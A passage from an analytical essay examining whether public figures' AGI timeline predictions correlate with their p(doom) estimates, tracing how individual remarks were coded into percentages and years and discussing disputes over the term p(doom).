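Among people with real figures for both questions, LeCun affects the correlation most. Wikipedia's table lists his p(doom) as below 0.01%, with a note that he thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out. His AGI date, "2040 2050+", comes from a table of predictions in El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), where they describe him as the most skeptical of the seven entries. They cite only "Interviews (2025)", so the exact years deserve little trust, but a more recent remark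 supports ranking his date last. When asked at a 2026 summit in India whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he answered, "Possibly not in mine," apparently meaning his lifetime (*LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026).

Adding LeCun brings the table to ten people and gives a rank correlation of 0.17, with a rough 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.7. His date rank is 10 and his doom rank is 1, the largest gap possible among ten people. The ordinary correlation, calculated from the years and percentages themselves, is 0.60 for the original nine and falls to −0.16 if LeCun is added with a date of 2045.

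Adding a second skeptic makes the rank correlation negative too, but it is hard to find one who has given both numbers. Andrew Ng said in 2025 that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can is "still decades away or longer", which Taylor filed under 2045, but Ng isn't in Wikipedia's table. If we invent a p(doom) for him of 1%, or any other figure below Roose's 10%, the rank correlation for the eleven people is −0.12.

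The investor Marc Andreessen and the software engineer Grady Booch both have doom probabilities of about zero in Wikipedia's table, but neither has a prediction in Taylor's collection. Their lack of worry doesn't mean they expect AGI late. Adding an unworried person with a date of 2026 would raise the original correlation from 0.62 to 0.69, while adding one with a date of 2045 instead would lower it to 0.17.

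| People included | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The original nine | 9 | +0.62 |
| Without Musk | 8 | +0.54 |
| Without Critch | 8 | +0.73 |
| With Yudkowsky at 2030 | 10 | +0.63 |
| With Yudkowsky at 2026 | 10 | +0.26 |
| With Mann, using his company's date | 10 | +0.64 |
| With Bengio | 10 | +0.48 |
| With Altman and Hassabis, both lowest on doom | 11 | +0.26 |
| With Altman and Hassabis, both highest on doom | 11 | +0.62 |
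| With LeCun | 10 | +0.17 |
| With LeCun, and Ng at an invented 1% | 11 | −0.12 |
| With Yudkowsky at 2030, Mann, Bengio and LeCun | 13 | +0.21 |

The last row uses no invented numbers. Its rough interval runs from −0.4 to 0.7, so even with the larger table, the correlation could be negative or positive. The last row is probably a fairer summary than +0.62 because it includes LeCun, who thinks AGI is far away. But he is the only one of the thirteen who does, and removing him would raise the correlation again.

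### The same people with different dates

The correlation depends as much on the choice of date list as on the choice of people. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list dates for six named people and for Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* team. Altman and Hassabis again have no usable doom figure, which leaves Amodei (2026–2027), Kokotajlo (2027), Musk (2029), Geoffrey Hinton (2028–2030) and LeCun. The rank correlation for these five is −0.89, using midpoints and the same doom figures from Wikipedia.

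This looks like strong support for the common belief, and it doesn't depend mainly on LeCun, since the correlation among the other four is still −0.78. It is more sensitive to Hinton, who has two entries for p(doom). His 10–20% takes other people's opinions into account, while his independent impression is above 50%. Using the independent impression changes the correlation for all five from −0.89 to −0.62.

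The clearest comparison is between the three people who have a date in both lists and a usable doom figure.

| Person | p(doom) | Date filed by jessicata | Date in El Louadi and Ben Romdhane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 15% | 2026 | 2029 |
| Amodei | 17.5% | 2028 | 2026–2027 |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 2035 | 2027 |

With Taylor's dates, the three people are in the same order on both measures, and the correlation is +1. With the other dates, it is −0.5, even though the people and their doom figures are the same.

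Both sets of dates have weaknesses. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane describe Musk's predictions as "consistent" and give 2029, citing his posts from 2025. But Taylor quotes him as saying, also in 2025, that digital superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Kokotajlo's 2027 comes from a scenario, and El Louadi and Ben Romdhane point out that its writers didn't claim everything in it would happen that year. His 2035 is the far end of a range.

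Taylor's list is the better source because it quotes the remarks, so readers can see how each one was converted to a year. This is a reason to prefer +0.62 to −0.89 as a description of these lists, but nine people are still not a good sample.

### Surveys and other attempts

A survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026 found that, as expected, people who gave earlier AGI dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). The organizers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, and for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They published results for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The median date was 2033 and the median risk was 25%. If the relationship is linear, differences in AGI dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in risk estimates (r²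 ≈ 0.06). The rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to just above zero. This is better evidence than the joined table, because everyone answered both questions at the same time and in the same wording. But the group was narrow. Nobody gave a date later than 2045 or a risk below 5%, so people like LeCun are missing here too.

Kokotajlo argued in a comment on the LessWrong version of Heninger's essay that AGI dates, the speed of progress around AGI and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated". He was a little surprised that people's opinions on these questions weren't already more closely related.

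Another commenter described how one view could produce several gloomy answers. Someone who thinks current research will stumble into AGI by default, with little warning, has reason to expect AGI soon and little time to make it safe or coordinate a response. But the commenter couldn't see why this view would make people think that governments and other institutions can't coordinate at all, a belief that often goes with it. Someone could hold that belief and still expect AGI in 2060. If much of people's p(doom) comes from opinions about institutions, a weak correlation with AGI dates is roughly what one would expect.

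No one seems to have published a correlation for the public statements of named people. Heninger's spot checks used anonymous survey answers, and only one of his three pairs compared the timing of human-level AI with extinction. He gave no coefficients, so he could easily have missed a correlation as weak as −0.25.

Heninger also discussed a graph Rob Bensinger posted on Twitter, which seemed to show some correlation between answers to two doom-related questions. The answers fell into two clusters, which Heninger thought could mean that most people's p(doom) is close to either 0 or 1. The graph carried a warning that it was "wildly out-of-date and chock full of huge outrageous errors", and Heninger didn't treat it as strong evidence.

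The magazine IEEE Spectrum came closer in 2023 with a scorecard of 22 AI experts' positions on two questions. According to The Decoder's summary, *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*, eight thought that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could lead to AGI, and four thought that AGI could lead to doomsday. The first question isn't about dates, but someone who thinks existing technology is enough would presumably expect AGI sooner.

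The two totals don't show whether the opinions are related, because that depends on how many of the four worried experts are also among the eight. If the opinions were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 8 × 4 / 22, or about 1.5 people. The usual correlation for yes-or-no answers would be +0.62 if all four were among the eight and −0.36 if none were. A positive value here would support the common belief, because "yes" to the first question stands for an earlier AGI.

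## How remarks become percentages and years

The +0.62 correlation uses a percentage and a year for each of nine people, but most of them never stated their views in that form. Somebody had to code each remark, meaning turn it into an entry that fits a list. Usually, a person says something in an interview, a reporter or compiler shortens it to a figure, other compilers copy the figure, and whoever calculates a correlation reduces it again to a single number. Checking an entry means tracing it back through these steps to what the person said.

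### From an asteroid to 0.01%

Yann LeCun's "<0.01%" looks the most exact of the low figures in Wikipedia's table. The table cites an April 2024 TechRadar news article, *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which gives the figure and adds that an asteroid is more likely to wipe people out. The article doesn't quote LeCun or mention where he said this. It ends by referring readers to a p(doom) list, and PauseAI's list has the same comparison beside LeCun's name. The figure may therefore have passed from one list into a news article and from there into another list, which now cites the article as evidence.

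LeCun did compare the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids in public, at a June 2023 debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. He and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, summarized LeCun's estimate as "as small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid". Turning this into a percentage requires an estimate for asteroids. According to a comment under the summary, Tegmark put that risk at 1 in 100 million, or 0.000001%, which is one ten-thousandth of the 0.01% in the lists.

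In an interview with the debate's moderator, Griffiths (2023), LeCun gave no number. He called AI safety "just another engineering problem", comparable to making jet engines reliable, and said that people wouldn't build advanced AI if they couldn't build it safely. Axios has since reported a different comparison, in which LeCun says that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A compiler starting from this remark would have needed an estimate for nuclear war, and would probably have ended up with a ceiling well above 0.01%.

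When LeCun joins the nine, he has the lowest p(doom) whatever his exact figure, as long as it is below Kevin Roose's 10%. The exact figure matters much more on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the gap between 0.000001% and 0.01% is as wide as the gap between 0.01% and 100%.

### Ranges and bounds

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90%, based on an August 2022 post about what might happen if someone developed very powerful AI soon. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. He was describing which answers he found overconfident, and his own estimate could have been anywhere in that range.

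A ranked list has to give each person one position, even someone who stated a range. Wikipedia's table lists both Karnofsky and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, at 10–90%. PauseAI places the two next to Emad Mostaque and Paul Christiano, who both have 50% in Wikipedia's table. The midpoint of 10–90% would put Karnofsky and Leike there, but it makes their range look the same as even odds, although somebody who won't rule out either 15% or 85% has said much less than somebody who gives 50%.

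The choice can also have a large effect on a correlation. Karnofsky has no date in Jessica Taylor's 2025 collection, so suppose, purely for illustration, that he had said 2040. Adding him to the nine people would give these results:

| Figure used for Karnofsky | Rank correlation with an invented date of 2040 |
|---|---|
| 10% | +0.22 |
| 50%, the midpoint | +0.54 |
| 90% | +0.73 |

Using the midpoint gives a correlation of +0.54, although his remark is consistent with anything from a weak correlation to a strong one. People with wide ranges end up near the middle of the doom order, where they contribute little to the correlation. If many people in a list gave ranges like this, their midpoints would tend to pull the correlation toward zero, whatever they believed.

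Among the original nine people, only Shane Legg has a very wide range, 5–50%. The correlation stays between +0.41 and +0.70 for every choice of values within the nine people's ranges, so it is positive whether or not midpoints are used.

The midpoint of a range depends on how it is calculated. Legg's range of 5–50% has an arithmetic midpoint of 27.5% and a geometric midpoint of about 16%, because √(5 × 50) ≈ 15.8. Dario Amodei's range of 10–25% has an arithmetic midpoint of 17.5% and the same geometric midpoint, because 10 × 25 also equals 250. Legg's estimate is therefore ten percentage points higher than Amodei's if arithmetic midpoints are used, but the two are equal if geometric midpoints are used. A chart can show whole ranges, as Simon Fraser University's does, but calculating a correlation requires either choosing one number per person or repeating the calculation with many values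 from each range.

A bound gives even less information than a range. Sam Altman's ">0%" comes from an October 2025 podcast, and Wikipedia's footnote gives his view as "Big enough to take seriously." Demis Hassabis has the same entry for a similar remark. No rule can turn "big enough to take seriously" into a percentage, because someone could take even a 0.1% risk seriously when the stakes are this high.

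The symbols also cause problems when somebody copies the column into a spreadsheet. Software can't average ">0%", so the obvious fix is to keep only the digits. Altman then has a p(doom) of 0, the same as Marc Andreessen and lower than LeCun. Dan Hendrycks's ">80%" becomes exactly 80%, below Andrew Critch's 85%, although Hendrycks's real figure could be higher. Leaving out Altman and Hassabis is safer, but it removes the heads of two leading AI companies from the comparison.

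### Several figures for one person

Geoffrey Hinton deliberately gave two probabilities of AI doom in a June 2024 question-and-answer session at METR, an organization that tests AI models. His independent impression, based on his own reasoning alone, was above 50%. His all-things-considered estimate, which also gave weight to other informed people's disagreement, was 10–20%.

Someone deciding how much to worry would normally want the all-things-considered estimate, because it uses more information. The independent impression is better for calculating a correlation, because estimates that people have adjusted toward one another are not fully independent. But hardly anyone else in the lists has specified which kind they gave, so using Hinton's independent impression could mean comparing it with other people's adjusted figures.

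Other sources give more figures for Hinton. TechRadar reports his estimate as a 10% chance that AI wipes people out within 20 years. PauseAI notes that he called good outcomes for humanity "Kinda 50-50" and had earlier mentioned 10%. It ranks him below its founder, Joep Meindertsma, who is at 40%, so it hasn't simply turned "50-50" into 50%. The "50-50" remark is about good outcomes, so subtracting it from 100% gives the chance of all other outcomes, which might include disappointing but not catastrophic ones.

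At a conference in 2024, Elon Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Hinton that it was "about 10% or 20% or something like that" (quoted in TechRadar). That October, at an investment summit in Riyadh, he spoke of a chance "that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, in Fortune). The lists and articles give different figures for him.

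| Source | Musk's figure |
|---|---|
| TechRadar, quoting him in 2024 | "about 10% or 20%" |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, quoting him in October 2024 | "10% to 20%" |
| eWeek, on his 2024 remarks | 20% |
| Copy of Wikipedia's table from August 2025 | c. 10–30% |
| Axios, September 2026 | Around 20% |
| Shendruk, September 2026 | 10–30% |
| Wikipedia's table, December 2026 | c. 10–20% |

eWeek kept only the upper figure. The 30% appears in neither quote, though Musk may have said it somewhere else. The August 2025 copy of Wikipedia's table, on a wiki called Sizzltek, already has it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists five people, and the other four figures match Wikipedia's table exactly, so hers may come from an older version of it. If so, Wikipedia's editors later changed the entry, but the old one lives on in an article.

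These differences have a small effect on the correlation. If Musk's figure is 20% instead of 15%, either as a flat figure or as the midpoint of 10–30%, he moves above Amodei in the doom order and the nine-person correlation falls from +0.62 to +0.56. A bigger problem is that Musk said he was agreeing with Hinton, so a table that includes both of them partly counts Hinton's opinion twice.

### The wrong person or the wrong question

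Wikipedia's table lists Daniel Kokotajlo at 70–80%, but in 2026 the developer of the searchable podcast index put both him and Scott Alexander at around 20%. Both figures come from the same interview, which the two men gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025, so the difference does not show that Kokotajlo changed his mind.

The transcript resolves the conflict by showing that the 20% is only Alexander's. Kokotajlo describes his p(doom) as "sort of infamously high, like 70%". Shortly afterwards, Alexander says that his own is the lowest on the *AI 2027* team, "more like 20%". A search could easily confuse the two because both guests answer the same question within a few minutes. Earlier in the interview, Alexander also gives 20% as the chance that events move as fast as in their scenario.

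Wikipedia's figure for Kokotajlo is close but not exact, because his answer doesn't include 80%. Replacing the figure's midpoint, 75%, with 70% lowers the nine-person correlation only from +0.62 to +0.60. Using the mistaken 20% would lower it to +0.39. No combination of values within the nine people's stated ranges produces a correlation that low, so one wrongly attributed remark can distort the correlation more than all the vague ones together.

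The same post about the podcast index credits Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, with a p(doom) of about 10%. Wikipedia's table gives 10% to Lex Fridman, who interviewed Pichai, and cites the transcript of their conversation. This looks like the same mistake, with the post attributing the interviewer's number to his guest. Pichai would be a tempting addition to a list with so few heads of large companies, so the error could easily spread.

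A number can also be reported as the answer to a different question. In his summary of the Toronto debate, von Wendt originally gave 10–50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected this in the comments. The 10–50% was about whether superhuman AI would arrive, and it wasn't Bengio's own estimate. It came from a show of hands he had asked for among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

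Von Wendt fixed the entry, but the mistake is especially misleading for anyone comparing AGI dates with doom figures. If it had remained, the doom column would have contained a forecast about AI's arrival. Comparing that forecast with Bengio's AGI date would have meant comparing two opinions about timing, which are bound to be related. Most people in these lists never see their entries, so they can't correct them.

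### One year, many events

The dates in Taylor's 2025 collection are hard to compare because they often refer to different events. Mostaque gives 2026 as the year when AI will probably be able to do any job "on the other side of a screen" better, faster and cheaper than a person. Musk also gives 2026, but for an AI smarter than any human at anything. Roose's date of 2027 requires only that a company claim to have built AGI, although he adds that the claim will be broadly true.

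The three people listed under 2028 didn't make the same prediction. Amodei described AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. Critch defined AGI as AI that can replace people at lower cost in most human jobs, with each job weighted by how much power it carries. Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI, but the quoted remark doesn't define the term.

Easy definitions of AGI can't fully explain the early dates, because Musk has perhaps the most demanding definition and is tied for the earliest date. If everyone adopted his definition, the other dates would presumably move later and his would still come first. Roose's place in the order is much less secure, because a company could claim to have AGI years before it has a system that meets Critch's definition.

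Outside the nine, the definitions vary even more. Hassabis wants to see AI invent a conjecture as important as the Riemann hypothesis, or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew, and thought this was three to five years away. The programmer Victor Taelin also chose a mathematical test, but a much easier one. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical reasoning. He offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, a prediction Taylor marked false.

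The choice of milestone can move one forecaster's date by more than three years. Taylor quotes Eli Lifland's median settings, which put an automated coder in May 2031, a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032 and superintelligence in July 2034. Among the nine people, all the dates except Kokotajlo's fall within five years of one another, so a good part of the spread could come from different definitions rather than disagreements about the pace of progress.

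Taylor thinks that "AGI" is becoming a less useful term and that predictions need measurable outcomes. But people can disagree about what a prediction means even when it includes a number. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged this false "in the relevant sense", because she didn't think that the number of lines mattered. A reader replied that counting lines was a fairly natural way to measure code, and that Amodei had probably meant that.

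### Relative dates and missing probabilities

Many people give a waiting time instead of a year. David Krueger said in 2025 that "we've got about 5 years", which Taylor filed under 2030. The conversion is simple if the compiler knows when the person spoke, but five years is a round number, so 2030 may be more exact than Krueger meant. A reader who found his remark in 2026 without its date might count from then and file it under 2031.

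Altman said that AGI would probably arrive "during this president's term", and Taylor filed the prediction under 2029. The term ends on January 20, 2029, so all but its last 20 days fall in 2028 or earlier. Filing the prediction under 2028 would be at least as reasonable, and would give Altman the same year as Legg instead of one year later.

Most of these remarks include no numerical probability. Amodei called his milestone "quite likely", Altman said "probably", and Krueger gave only a time. A compiler who treats all three as median dates assumes that each person meant about 50%, although "quite likely" suggests more.

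Sometimes the speaker gave a probability that the collection leaves out. A LessWrong user called Testingthewaters predicted a small language model that would keep learning as it was used. Taylor quoted a sentence that begins "I believe that within 6 months". In the comments, Testingthewaters pointed to another passage from the same post, which gave the prediction about a 75% chance of coming true by February 1, 2026.

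Where the probabilities do survive, they can show that two people filed under the same year disagree. Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, while Critch gave a 75% chance by the end of that year. If both meant the same thing by AGI, Critch would expect it sooner, because he must have passed 50% at some earlier date. A rough conversion assumes that the chance of AGI arriving, if it hasn't already, is the same every year. If a person gives probability p to AGI within t years, the median waiting time m is:

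m = t × ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

For p = 75%, m is exactly half of t. Critch spoke in 2025, so his median would fall between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027, depending on the month he spoke. This assumes a constant yearly chance, which is crude. Taylor notes that Critch also gave probabilities for other years, which would be a better source for his median. Still, moving him from 2028 to 2027 lowers the nine-person correlation from +0.62 to +0.46, because he has the highest p(doom) of the nine.

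Ege Erdil's entry, by contrast, is too early. Taylor filed his remark about the full automation of remote work under 2035, but Erdil gave it only about a 30% chance within ten years. The same formula gives a median of about 2044. Erdil and Mostaque describe much the same event, the automation of work that people do at a computer, so the gap between their forecasts is closer to two decades than to the nine years between their entries.

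### The rule in the MIRI dataset

When AI Impacts cleaned up the MIRI dataset, it recorded up to two dates for each remark instead of giving every remark a median date. The "maximum improbable year" is the last year by which the remark implies AI is less likely than not to exist. The "minimum probable year" is the first year by which the remark implies AI is more likely than not to exist.

For example, "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a maximum improbable year of 2080. It gives no minimum probable year, because the speaker might expect AI in 2081 or never. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. Applying the rule to some of the remarks in Taylor's collection shows how much information a single year can leave out. The table includes two skeptical remarks, by the entrepreneur Bindu Reddy and the technology writer Daniel Jeffries.

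| Person | Remark in 2025 | Filed under | Last year less likely than not | First year more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy | AGI that automates work is at least 18 months away | 2026 | 2026 | None |
| Jeffries | AI won't do any job a human can within one or two years | 2027 | 2027 | None |
| Legg | 50% chance of AGI within three years | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Critch | 75% chance by the end of 2028 | 2028 | None | 2028 |
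| Altman | AGI probably during this president's term | 2029 | None | 2029 |
| Krueger | About five years | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Strong AGI in five to ten years | 2035 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Erdil | 30% chance within ten years | 2035 | 2035 | None |

Taylor's collection lists early years for Reddy and Jeffries, but both were arguing that AI would take longer than others thought. A program that read only the year would count Reddy among the people with the shortest timelines, alongside Musk. Under the AI Impacts rule, her remark only rules out an early date.

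The two years are bounds on what a person believes, and they can be very loose. If an interviewer asks someone who expects AI by 2020 whether it will exist in 2060, the person will say yes, and their minimum probable year becomes 2060. The rule also turns "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD" into a minimum probable year of 3000. AI Impacts therefore warns that people really think AI becomes more likely than not earlier than its chart of minimum probable years suggests.

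Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reduce each prediction to a single "median" date. AI Impacts points out that this method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" some 50 years apart, because it may treat the second as a range and take its midpoint. The speakers probably didn't mean such different things. In AI Impacts' version of the dataset, the median is 2033 for the maximum improbable year and 2037 for the minimum probable year, compared with 2030 for Armstrong and Sotala's dates.

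For a correlation, the rule is useful mainly because it shows which pairs of people a list can put in order. A list shows that one person has an earlier median than another only if the first person's earliest probable year comes before the second person's latest improbable year. Critch's median is earlier than Krueger's, for example, but the remarks don't show whether Kokotajlo's is earlier or later than Krueger's.

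The nine people form 36 pairs, and the rule can order the dates in only 22 of them. In 17 of the 22, the person with the later date also has the higher p(doom). This agrees with the positive correlation and doesn't require converting anyone's remark into a median. But the 22 pairs aren't 22 separate pieces of evidence, because they come from the same few people, and the later date in each pair belongs to one of four people: Krueger, Mowshowitz, Legg or Kokotajlo. The rule also uses each speaker's own milestone, so Roose's prediction about a company's claim still counts as an AGI date.

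### Whether a hunch is worth coding

Some critics think that doom figures carry no information, however carefully compilers code them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who forecast extinction from AI have no special knowledge, evidence or models to make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Shendruk quotes them and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She contrasts it with the chance of rain, which forecasters base on physics and centuries of records, and with the risk of dying in a plane crash, which is based on a hundred years of aviation.

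Shendruk doesn't think averaging estimates helps. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, with 169 participants, estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group. She writes that combining them turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. She also cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers whose organizers acknowledged that experts often forecast badly. In her view, a famous researcher's p(doom) is supported only by the researcher's reputation.

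Both skeptics and people at the high end of the scale distrust these estimates. Hinton, who has given several figures, also dismissed such estimates as wild guesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky is above 95% in Wikipedia's table, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book he wrote with Nate Soares, also expresses concerns about assigning a p(doom).

The objection is a convincing reason not to treat these lists as measurements of risk. If nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance of extinction, the median of 39 public figures' answers isn't a sound estimate either. But a correlation between these probabilities and AGI dates only describes opinions. Voters who rate the economy from 0 to 10 may know little about economics, but a pollster can still use their ratings to find out whether people who are pessimistic about the economy are also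 pessimistic about crime. Similarly, Kokotajlo's gut feeling of 70% is good evidence that he is more worried than Alexander, although it is poor evidence about the future.

It is good evidence only if the feeling is reasonably stable, however. Suppose that researchers asked the same people both questions again a month later, and that the answers to each question correlated with the first set at 0.7. If the fluctuations were random and unrelated, the standard formula would be:

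observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(0.7 × 0.7)

The observed correlation would then be 0.7 times the underlying one, so the −0.25 from the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders would correspond to about −0.36 without the noise. The 0.7 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how stable these answers are. But random guesswork tends to hide a relationship between the two opinions and is unlikely to create a strong one.

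Errors that affect both numbers in the same direction are more serious, because they can create a correlation where none exists. A compiler who thinks of someone as a doomer might read a vague remark about AGI as an early year and a vague remark about risk as a high percentage. The list would then seem to confirm the common belief that the two go together, but only because the compiler already held it. Most of the placements in AI Opinions are editors' estimates, so a correlation based on them would partly measure what the editors think people like Altman and Hassabis believe.

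## Which catastrophe, by when, and on what condition

Even a correctly copied percentage can mislead, because two people who both say 20% may be answering different questions. They may have different catastrophes in mind, allow different amounts of time, or assume different conditions. Differences in timeframe and assumptions matter most when the percentages are compared with AGI dates, because they can produce a correlation through arithmetic alone.

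### Extinction, takeover or a ruined future

Paul Christiano appears at 50% in the 39-person table, but he has published figures for several outcomes. In *My views on "doom"*, Christiano (2023) distinguished between dying and having a bad future, since AI systems could take over without killing everyone. He also separated being killed by AI from surviving it but dying soon afterwards from something else in a world that AI had sped up. Young (2023) reproduced the full breakdown in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*.

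| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from deaths with other causes, 15% from other failures such as a permanent dystopia |

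The 50% listed for Christiano in the 39-person table is his 46%, rounded up. A footnote there gives him about 20% for human extinction, but his 20% was for most humans dying, by which he meant more than half, as he explained in the comments. A compiler who wanted one number could choose 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% without misquoting him. Among the nine people in the joined table, 11% would make him the second least worried, while 46% would put him near the middle. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, because he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

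Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction, a dictatorship or a terrible war. Axios reports Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% as a chance of human extinction. Someone who gives 25% to all very bad outcomes might give only 5% to extinction, so the two figures don't show which man thinks extinction is more likely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom, and he includes cases where humans doom themselves and AI is only one of the causes.

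People also disagree about whether losing control to AI counts as doom. The usual definition of p(doom) includes it, but in *quick polls on agi doom*, about 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. A reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) gave the example of Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very probably disempower humanity but do not expect it to kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment and gives a p(doom) of 90%, while Bob counts only extinction and gives 5%. A list would put them at opposite ends although they expect the same outcome. Conversely, *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same p(doom), one of whom expects AI to strip humans for their atoms, while the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies.

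Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of 12% and put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A commenter on Christiano's post gave a p(doom) of 60% and a 10% chance of extinction by 2050. The commenter's p(doom) is five times Buterin's, although their estimates of extinction by 2050 are close.

### Ten years, a century or ever

FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Evan Hubinger as giving his figure for "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. He was endorsing a post by Jacob Coxon, who had written "by the end of the decade", presumably around 2030. The two deadlines are about six years apart.

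Most people give no deadline. In the 39-person table, only three people have a footnote with one: Hubinger, someone who allows until 2100, and someone who allows a hundred years. Christiano's ten years start when powerful AI arrives, so their end date depends on when he expects that to happen. PauseAI similarly describes his risk as adding up to 50% by the time of human-level AI. King reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman, listed at 10%, apparently means the chance that AI *ever* kills us.

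Some estimates with different deadlines can still be compared, because the chance of an event can't fall when it has more time to happen. If Hubinger gives extinction more than 10% within a decade, he must also give it more than 10% over all time, which is higher than Fridman's 10%. But if Hubinger had given 5% within a decade, nobody could tell which of them was more worried, because Fridman's 10% is compatible with almost any ten-year figure up to 10%.

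The choice of deadline matters a lot for people who think that AGI is far away but dangerous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of King's post, *stop talking about p doom*, described people who think that existing language models will not lead to AGI, but that real AGI will be hard to align. They could give a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030, so a compiler who had only the 2030 number would take them for optimists.

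### If someone builds superintelligence

Geoffrey Irving's 50% applies only if someone creates superintelligence. Converting it to an overall probability requires his estimate of how likely that is. His overall figure would be at least 45% if he thought it was 90% likely, but could be as low as 20% if he thought it was 40% likely. A list that omits the condition would rank him level with Emad Mostaque, whose 50% is unconditional.

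Other conditions concern what people do about the danger. The founder of 15.ai gives a less than 1% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, reasoning that humanity will find ways to intervene. An older copy of PauseAI's list describes Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction within 30 years "if unregulated". The two figures therefore rest on nearly opposite assumptions about whether people will respond.

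Christiano put the chance that AI built by humans takes over at 15%, allowing for the efforts he expects people to make to prevent it. In the comments, he said it would be more like 50% if nobody tried. Changing that assumption alone more than triples his estimate.

Christiano's recent remarks are hard to compare with his older ones because they depend on different conditions. In September 2026, around the time he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it is built "without more robust alignment", according to Axios. "Expect" suggests a probability above 50%, and he gave only 22% for a takeover in 2023. But the 22% also covered futures in which alignment improves or nobody builds superintelligence, so the two statements don't show that he has become more worried.

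### Arguments over dropping the term

King thinks people who want to reduce the risk should stop using "p(doom)" entirely. He gives four of its meanings, including the chance that AI kills us within 5–10 years and the chance that we die shortly after AGI arrives, and says there are about ten more. People who argue over their figures may really disagree about whether language models can become AGI, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align. A single percentage doesn't show which of these separate questions is in dispute.

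He also thinks the term is unpersuasive. Explicit probabilities seem strange to most people, and campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without focusing on such numbers. Worse, some people now give a high p(doom) to show they belong to the group that worries about AI. If they give early AGI dates for the same reason, the two numbers would be correlated even if nobody had inferred one from the other.

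Eliezer Yudkowsky dislikes both AI timelines and p(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes him as saying that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up timelines at parties, and that they then started trading p(doom) instead. He objects that a useful figure would depend on what people do, that people with the same figure may have very different ideas of how AI works, and that most people lack the calibration training to give a meaningful number. He also thinks that forcing intuitions into numbers can distort them, and that p(doom) has become a "weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

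That question is ambiguous too. In the replies, readers asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the chance of extinction to 10%, 1% or zero. One of them thought it was totally reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover, and crazy to discuss the risk without ever giving a bottom line. But the same reader complained that "doom" mixes takeover with extinction and other events that have quite different probabilities.

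Defenders mostly value p(doom) as a way to start a conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking people at AI companies for their number. An answer below 1% suggests that the person doesn't know the arguments, and after an answer of 80% the conversation can move on to what the person should do. The post concedes that the number isn't very useful between two people who already know the subject. Zvi Mowshowitz has defended the term because it is catchy enough to get people thinking about the risk at all.

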